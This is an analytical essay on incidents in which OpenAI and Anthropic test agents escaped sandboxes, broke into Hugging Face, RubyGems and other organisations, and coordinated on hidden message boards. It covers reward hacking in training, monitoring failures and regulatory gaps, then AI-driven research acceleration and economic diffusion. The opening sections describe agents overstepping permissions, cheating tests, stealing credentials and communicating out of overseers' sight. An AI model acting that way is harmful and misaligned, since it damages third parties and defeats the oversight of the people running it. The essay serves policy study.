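Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI. It went to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, and announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI, after its own investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

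OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read models' chains of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident.

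### Incidents that came to light later

In May, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a service where programmers publish and download software written in the Ruby language. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that they uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages on 11 and 12 May. The agents were using other people's servers to collect free, publicly available documents from British local government websites. RubyGems had to stop accepting new users for four days. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that the RubyGems team fixed only in July. The team found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but the outside researchers who later investigated the attack say they can't rule it out entirely.

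For four months the public did not know who had done this. On 11 September, an outside non-profit called Nightingale Collective traced the packages to OpenAI, partly because hundreds of them had "oai" in their name or author field. CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reported that OpenAI then confirmed it and described its agents' tasks as benign. They may well have been, but that doesn't excuse the attempt to steal keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, people in the RubyGems community told Nightingale that OpenAI had never informed them it was responsible. A week before tracing the packages, Nightingale had revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as another message board.

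Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face investigation, or it found the attack and didn't tell the victim. He considers both bad. The first is worse for anyone trying to judge how often such incidents happen, because it means that a developer's own count may be far too low.

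An Australian government health portal was also breached in June. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* mentions the breach among the incidents that emerged after the Hugging Face attack, and notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told European regulators.

Anthropic's models have done similar things. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers both companies' incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations while being tested for hacking ability, in some cases as far back as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests and that a malicious package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth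 case. Amodei calls his company's incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe.

METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents built by leading AI companies defied their users' wishes, escaped from a sandbox or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count includes more than break-ins, but it still makes it hard to attribute the July attack to one company's bad luck.

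### Faulty tests, bad habits and missing alarms

Some of the trouble came from how developers had set up their tests. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations are the clearest example. At OpenAI, broken tasks caused a lot of the trouble. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. The sandboxes also relied on a shared service with internet access so that agents could download software packages. OpenAI had tested this setup, but the agents got through it using flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's maker knew about, so it would be a little unfair to call it a misconfiguration.

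The models had also learned bad habits in training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal research model that did most of the damage. During that run, the model tried increasingly often to cheat by searching for hidden files and probing the systems around it, and the training rewarded these attempts. In another case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high reward. Forbidden communication between agents also increased, and OpenAI thinks this came from training models to work in teams.

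A model in training can pick up habits from faults in its test environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model behind the July attack had been in training during the weeks when the first message board existed and agents could get onto the internet. When OpenAI closed those routes in early July, agents running the same model found new ones within days. The developer of such a model may have to repair both the environment and the model, whereas a programmer who fixes a leak in ordinary software doesn't have to worry that the software has learned to look for leaks.

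Even so, the same model behaves very differently in different settings. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Customers therefore get a considerably safer system than the one in the laboratory. A developer who wants to know the worst a model can do has to remove its safeguards first, so the most dangerous moment may come before release. The bus app's testers, by contrast, see its faults while they are still harmless.

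Better monitoring might have stopped the attack without any improvement in the model. Staff had a good reason to end the test on 27 June, when they linked the alarm to agents using an improvised message board. Vivek Haldar's blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* calls the attack more of a systems problem than an alignment problem. That seems a reasonable description of the July attack, but it is less clear whether it will fit later models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In early July, OpenAI tightened security and the agents got out again, which supports the researchers' view.

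### A small accident and a larger fear

Amodei acknowledges that the attack hurt nobody and cost little, but argues that a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could have been catastrophic. He fears an internet-wide botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which he thinks could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

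The strength of this argument depends on why the damage was small, and OpenAI's containment was not the reason. The agents had got through the sandbox, and OpenAI did not discover what they were doing at Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. Much of the activity stopped early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended for reasons Wijk and colleagues don't know. Amodei is right that a company can't take much comfort from a small loss when it did so little to limit it.

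His argument also depends on agents wanting, or at least causing, much more destruction once they become capable of it, and the evidence for this is mixed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, writes in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the system was trying to cheat on a test and had not formed a goal of its own, though he still expects more incidents like it.

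Some agents refused to join in. One read the message board, noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face, and concluded in its reasoning, "clearly unethical. We won't." A few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. But these scruples could be weak. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it should not harm real systems and held back until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission and carried on.

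Agents can also do harm unintentionally. They knocked out a service inside OpenAI by overloading it, and they stopped RubyGems from accepting new users while collecting council documents. More capable agents could cause bigger side effects in the same way, which makes part of Amodei's argument plausible even to those who find the botnet he describes far-fetched. His assumption that misalignment will stay at a similar level is weaker. GPT-6 Astra stayed within its permissions in OpenAI's follow-up test but not in the British AI Security Institute's simulation, so nobody can predict with much confidence whether the next swarm would behave better.

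One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". An article in Lawfare expresses suspicion of such language because an alarming story about what a model can do also advertises the model, though it doesn't accuse OpenAI of staging the attack. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to descriptions of the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy, which she thinks draw attention away from inadequate safeguards and the people responsible for them.

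On this reading, the incidents look like industrial accidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses a term that the sociologist Charles Perrow made famous in 1984. In a normal accident, several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, in a system too complex and too fast for its operators to keep up. The July attack fits this description well, with its broken tasks, unknown software flaws, ignored alarm and missing monitors. Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought they were bound to happen in certain systems however carefully people ran them, and he wanted societies to give up some of those systems, including nuclear power.

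Harm has also occurred during tests in other industries. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test. Governments usually regulate the work itself at dangerous plants and laboratories, whether or not there is a product to sell, through licences, containment, inspections and compulsory reports. So someone who regards the July attack as an ordinary industrial accident has good reason to want rules for work inside AI companies. That view is an argument against panic, but it does not support treating a frontier model under test like an unreleased app.

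Laboratory rules would need some changes to work for AI. Unlike a virus, which escapes through whatever gap exists, these agents searched for gaps and told one another what they found. A laboratory also keeps an inventory of its pathogens and would normally know if one had caused an outbreak, whereas OpenAI apparently could not or did not say for four months that its agents had attacked RubyGems.

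Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson predates the July attack and is about people who misuse AI, so it doesn't address this problem. But resilience, which they want society to invest in, did help. Hugging Face detected the attack and cancelled the stolen credentials without assistance from OpenAI. Other victims may be less well equipped, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves name schools, hospitals and small government agencies as poorly defended.

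Their objections to extraordinary government intervention also have less force here. A duty to contain and monitor internal tests would respond to harm that has already happened, and it would apply to the company whose agents caused that harm. A legislature could pass it in the usual way. But their claim about deployment is no longer reassuring after these incidents. They could reply that an agent with tools and a way to reach the internet is already deployed, even if its developer doesn't call it that. In that case, deployment can happen inside a company before customers, professions or regulators have had a chance to slow it down.

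### What a release rule would miss

A week after OpenAI's announcement, Toner (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the attack had exposed a "huge blind spot in AI policy". She directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. A law that applies only once a company puts a model on sale may not cover the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

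The European Union's AI Act essentially covers models that a company has placed on the European market, and its application to models in development or internal use is uncertain. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the most likely legal reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part alongside the internal model. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face. The internal model could not have triggered the duty to report by itself, but once Sol had triggered it, the duty covered the internal model too. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack.

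Rules triggered by death or injury can take effect too late, as can rules triggered by release. California's law on frontier AI requires companies to report certain safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The institute points out that an agent could escape from its sandbox and carry out a cyberattack without meeting that definition.

A rule that starts at release would also come too late for anyone to act on the early warning signs. By 9 July, agents had been leaving one another notes for eight weeks, had taken administrator control of an internal service, and had tried to steal keys from RubyGems users. Those users had not bought anything from OpenAI, and the risk to them did not depend on whether the model was on sale.

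## How fast AI development moves and how far AI drives it

The third assumption of the ordinary product cycle is that corrections keep up with changes to the product. Programmers who learn of a fault in the bus app can fix it within a week, and the app does not change in the meantime. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first note that one agent left for another and the alarm that exposed the attack on Hugging Face. Whether that is a long time depends on how fast the models are changing.

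### Growth during a delay

Suppose a quantity doubles every *T* months and people need *L* months to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and put it in place. The quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) in that time. If the doubling time is four months, a one-year response allows three doublings, a factor of 8, and a two-year response allows six, a factor of 64.

| Doubling time | 3-month response | 6-month response | 1-year response | 2-year response |
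|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 10.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times | about 290 times |

Only the ratio of *L* to *T* matters, so fast change doesn't weaken the third assumption if the people making corrections speed up by the same factor, perhaps with AI's help. A given delay matters more when the doubling time is shorter. If a legislature takes two years to act instead of one, the quantity ends up about three times as large if it doubles every seven months, and eight times as large if it doubles every four. Over OpenAI's 68 days, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 at the four-month rate.

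Among measures of AI, the length of task that a model can complete has the best record, but it doesn't measure harm. A model that can work for 16 hours isn't twice as dangerous as one that can work for eight, because harm also depends on what the tasks are, who can use the model, what it tries to do and how well its possible victims defend themselves. Nobody has measured harm for long enough to calculate a doubling time for it. The factor of 8 means that rules written for agents that can do two hours' work may take effect when agents can do two days' work. Such rules might still be good enough, but rule-makers would have had no chance to test them on those agents.

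### Doubling times and their weak points

The usual figures for *T* come from METR's time horizon. In January 2026 METR revised the measure, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. On the revised measure, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May the British AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time instead of half the time. Anthropic said in June that the doubling time was roughly four months.

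The faster trend depends heavily on a few recent models, which are the ones METR can measure least precisely. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range spans over a year of progress. The test contained only 19 software tasks that would take a person longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

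The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do in order to put an upper limit on the model's ability. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR can tell that it is better than its predecessors but not by how much, so the acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. METR had even more trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when cheating left it without a figure it trusted.

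The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests on one scale, so it depends less on any single test. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its later estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. So on this index, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

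In April 2026 Epoch AI checked whether the speed-up was only a result of the method used to measure it. It fitted eight curves, the slowest a straight line, to four measures of capability, and tried four ways of choosing the data points. One way filled in the gaps between record-setting models with straight lines, so that a company's more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, whichever way it chose the points, and linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

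Reasoning models might explain a single jump in speed even if AI did not help with the research. Part of the gain may also be temporary, because developers have been putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and they can't keep increasing that share once it is a large part of the total. The more worrying possibility is that each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

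### A simple model of AI helping to build AI

Let *A* stand for the capability of the best AI at a given time, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^*b*

The number *c* stands for everything that AI doesn't supply, such as staff, chips and money. The exponent *b* is the net result of two opposing effects. A more capable model helps researchers more, which raises *b*, but research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, which lowers it.

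Each time *A* doubles, the speed of progress is multiplied by 2^*b*. If *b* is zero, the extra difficulty cancels AI's extra help and progress is steady. If *b* is −0.5, progress slows to about 71% of its former speed with each doubling, even though AI is helping more. If *b* is 0.5, progress speeds up by about 41% with each doubling.

Growth is explosive only if *b* is above 1. The time that *A* takes to double changes by a factor of 2^(1−*b*) from one doubling to the next, so with *b* at 0.5 each doubling takes longer than the last. With *b* at 1, doublings come at regular intervals, and above 1 they come faster each time. With *b* at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity in twice the time of the first doubling. No real quantity can reach infinity, so something the model leaves out, such as the supply of chips or the time that experiments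 take, would set the pace long before then. People use "recursive self-improvement" for any *b* above zero, which makes many arguments about it confusing.

The value of *b* also depends on how one measures *A*. Since 2024 the best models have gained about the same number of points each year on Epoch's index, which looks like a *b* of zero. Over roughly the same period, their time horizon has doubled at fairly regular intervals, which looks like a *b* of 1. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to choose a scale on which past progress is a straight line and see whether it bends upwards.

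Even if it does bend, AI may not be the cause. A company that buys more chips and hires more researchers will speed up even if *b* is zero, because *c* has grown. Estimating *b* requires separating AI's help from everything else that changed at the same time. METR's *Notes*, a list of its less polished research, includes a July 2026 summary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Such models need internal company data that outsiders seldom see.

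### Code counts, surveys and an index from Anthropic

Anthropic, which has published more of this data than most companies, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Research output need not have grown as much, because researchers also have to choose questions, run experiments and interpret results. A standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, accounts for this by raising each input to the power of its share in the work. If code makes up half of the work and nothing else changes, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output, and if it makes up a third, output doubles.

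Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several similar models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled output per Anthropic researcher. He presents this as his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. He also assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. There is some reason to doubt this, because METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic's figure covers only code that the company accepted, which weakens the objection, but accepted changes can still be longer than necessary.

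Asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR then began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, paid $50 an hour. But as AI improves, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it for comparison. METR (2026) explained in February that the programmers and tasks AI helps most may be missing from the trial, so the true speed-up could be much higher than the measured one.

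METR raised similar doubts about Anthropic's staff survey in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more finely graded answer options. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

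In September Anthropic published a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, it is hard to work out from them how much faster development has become. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take three quarters of the time, a speed-up of only a third. The gain could be larger if Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking what it did.

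Forecasts based on such figures differ widely. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In February, Kwa had published a simple model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The support for Todd's forecast is weak because it extrapolates from six months of Anthropic's ratings of itself.

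### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the question comes from a study that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR staff investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, staff numbers, and figures for spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring AI's effect on research spent a lot of time helping METR.

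METR considered a marked speed-up surprising, according to the German translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It reasoned that AI research has diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of computing power, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to make up the difference. In the model above, METR expected the rising difficulty to offset most of AI's help. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

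Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of Epoch's index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's summary of this result, that Anthropic made as much progress on tests in one year as in the previous two. After weighing the rest of the evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

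METR thinks AI probably caused most of the change, and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates AI's share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant and that it rarely contributes anything without their help, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

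Staff who used the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because the answers came from informal Slack polls and partly because a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The gap between a factor of 12 and a factor of 2 may reflect how much of the work still depends on other things, or how badly people judge their own productivity, but there is no way to tell which from the polls.

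The result depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The safety report for Claude Haiku 5.5, published earlier, put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. thezvi concedes that, looking only at released models, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

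METR gives several reasons it might have overestimated the speed-up. The index uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving less at vaguer work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice.

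Readers can't check much of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing the details would add to the acceleration METR was measuring, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

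### Twice as fast, with less than a doubling from AI

Anthropic seemed to say something different in its August risk report, three months before METR's study. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In September it again reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

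These statements can both be true because they make different comparisons. METR's factor of two compares Anthropic's current pace of progress with its pace in an earlier period. Anthropic's statement compares its current pace with what it would be now if nobody there used AI. METR's central estimates are that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 2 and would be 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than double.

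The calculation leaves out any help Anthropic already got from AI in the earlier period. If a fifth of the earlier pace also came from AI, the present pace without AI would be 1.0, and AI would have doubled it after all. AI's multiplier also varies across the range of estimates for the present pace. With the same 80% share, it is 2.1 if the present pace is 3 and about 1.2 if the pace is 1.3.

Timing may explain some of the difference, since METR's data run through the end of October and the latest models pushed its estimate up. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so a full year of fast progress can't all be attributed to AI. However, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the report, thinks its findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

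The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the public record showed no intelligence explosion. In his reading, OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on real research tasks from the company. Epoch's steady index also fits his view. METR's study weakens his argument for Anthropic, because the speed-up appears in models that nobody outside the company could test. But the study covers only one company, and Anthropic could have been catching up with rivals for part of the year, so it could have sped up without the frontier moving any faster.

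The study is decent evidence that *b* was above zero at Anthropic in 2026, if its index is a fair scale, but it can't show how far above. METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding and changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the investigation. thezvi, who expects full recursive self-improvement to end very badly, writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. One year of data can't settle whether difficulty will catch up with AI's help before then.

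### The dispute over limits on AI methods

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor gave several reasons to expect slower progress in AI methods. The number of AI research papers doubles in less than two years, but they doubt that new central ideas appear nearly as fast. Researchers tend to cluster around whatever is popular, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the approach behind all of today's frontier models. The transformer, a neural network design, has dominated for most of the last ten years despite well-known weaknesses.

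Narayanan and Kapoor support the point with a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects. It is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers, so a flood of AI-written research could make a field more conservative. Narayanan and Kapoor add that hardware shortages have held AI back before, that cost still limits some new methods, and that companies have become more secretive about their research.

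Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the measures of progress. They compare AI research to climbing a mountain with false summits. Researchers design a test that looks like the peak, and when models pass it, everyone sees how much higher the mountain goes. In 1956, for example, the founders of the field hoped to make significant progress towards general AI with ten people in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI might one day improve its own methods without limit, but think its role in research will more likely grow gradually.

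The AI Futures Project calls this its main point of disagreement with the essay. The group accepts that conformity could slow AI research, as it could any research, but says the essay gives little reason to think this is happening now. They also agree that automation will be gradual, but don't find that reassuring, because exponential growth has no sudden jumps either. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the next, but which nobody would want to ski down.

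The AI Futures Project's reply also addresses how much experience AI needs in order to learn. Self-driving cars took decades, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some can manage after ten or twenty hours. The group concludes that the real limit is data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, and sees no reason why AI should stop at the human level. The comparison somewhat understates the experience teenagers draw on, since they have spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move before their first lesson. But it does show that learning to drive doesn't require two decades of practice on public roads.

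AI Futures also points out that AI companies can easily adopt AI because they are lightly regulated, their staff are skilled users, and they can try a new model the day it is ready. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in hospitals and law firms mostly don't apply to AI companies.

METR's findings partly support both sides. Researchers at Anthropic still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, which fits the gradual increase that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But the pace has roughly doubled during that increase, and METR did not find that a shortage of ideas or hardware was about to stop it. The argument about stale ideas may apply over a longer period, because a field can improve its scores for years by refining a design that it will eventually have to replace.

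Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still hold that the pace of development matters little to AI's effects on the world. But the pace does matter for the third assumption, because it determines how soon the people responsible for containing an internal model have to deal with a more capable one.

### Quick repairs and slow ones

In the lag formula, doubling the pace of progress has the same effect as doubling the delay, because halving *T* and doubling *L* both double the exponent. If METR's factor of two also applied to task length, a doubling time of four months would become two months. By the time a response that takes a year was ready, task length would be 64 times its starting value instead of 8 times. METR has not shown that the factor applies to task length, and a speedup at Anthropic alone would not halve the doubling time for the whole industry.

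Many corrections take much less than a year. Hugging Face cancelled its stolen credentials within days, and a company can put a new filter around a model or take it offline about as quickly. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 4% in a week, so repairs this fast can keep up with AI development as long as somebody notices the fault.

METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Anthropic finished training new models during it. If the length of tasks that models can do keeps doubling about every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in 11 weeks. Laws take longer still, and they are the only correction that people outside the companies can insist on. At the same rate of growth, a law that takes two years to pass has to work for models that can do tasks 64 times as long as the models that prompted it could do.

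The two remedies are to respond faster and to slow development. According to WPXI, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks.

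## How fast AI spreads through work and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI methods could improve very quickly and still take decades to change the economy. If so, the fourth assumption of the ordinary product cycle, gradual spread, would hold for AI. Gradual spread limits how many people encounter a fault before someone reports it, and it lets other hospitals learn from one hospital's trouble with a new tool.

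### From a new method to a changed firm

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, and it can require firms, laws and habits to change. Slides on their argument split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and give examples, measures and limits on speed.

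| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of people working with and without the product | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
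| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Developers find it hard to turn a model into a product partly because organisations don't write down much of what they know. Developers may have to learn how each industry works, and sometimes each firm, and customers hesitate to share sensitive data. General methods don't remove this work. Social media recommendation systems use general machine learning, but programmers still write the code around them by hand, sometimes about a million lines of it.

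Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Slow adoption also holds back the products, since developers improve them by watching people use them.

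Even a model that performs well on a job's main task may not replace the people who do the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. In his slides, Narayanan cites projections that radiology will keep growing for decades, although nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists still outperform AI. He suggests a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

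### Forty years of electric power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. For nearly 40 years afterwards, electric dynamos were everywhere, but their effect did not show up in productivity statistics.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts gained little. The large gains came after owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the whole factory around the order of the work. They also had to change how they hired and trained people, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. Firms in many industries learned this by experiment, which took decades.

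A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but otherwise works as before resembles the factory owner who switched to electric power but kept the old drive shafts, so the comparison with electrification gives good reason to expect delay. It is a weaker guide to how long the delay will last, because a factory owner had to buy motors and perhaps put up a new building, while an office can rearrange its work without construction. Electrification's slow payoff is also a poor guide to when harm begins, because a technology can hurt people as soon as others start using it, whether or not it has made anyone more productive. Electric wires were already killing people in New York in the 1880s, decades before electricity did much for factory productivity.

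### Many users, few hours

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, describe the survey behind this figure as the first nationally representative one in the United States. But most people used the tools only occasionally, so AI assisted 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. This implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it, since both ends of the range are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours.

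Adoption of generative AI looks fast compared with that of personal computers. Generative AI reached 40% of people within two years, while personal computers reached 20% within three years of going on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive, while chatbots are cheap or free, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spend using each. The figure of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users also leaves out hours of use, because a person who asks for one recipe counts as much as a person who works with the chatbot all day.

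Use at work has grown since 2024, though most of it is still light. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% used it every day. The trend in daily use depends on the starting point. Allen's figures imply that it grew by roughly a third in a year, from about 9% in November 2024. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* compares two August figures from the same survey project and finds almost no change, from 12.1% to 12.6%. The quarterly figures are too noisy to show whether adoption has stalled.

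Estimates of time saved are steadier. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, generative AI saved 2.16% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62% a year earlier. That averages about 52 minutes per 40-hour week across all workers. The 2.16% figure is more than twice the top of the productivity range for 2024, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. It also relies on users' estimates of how much longer their work would have taken without AI, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial made large errors in similar estimates.

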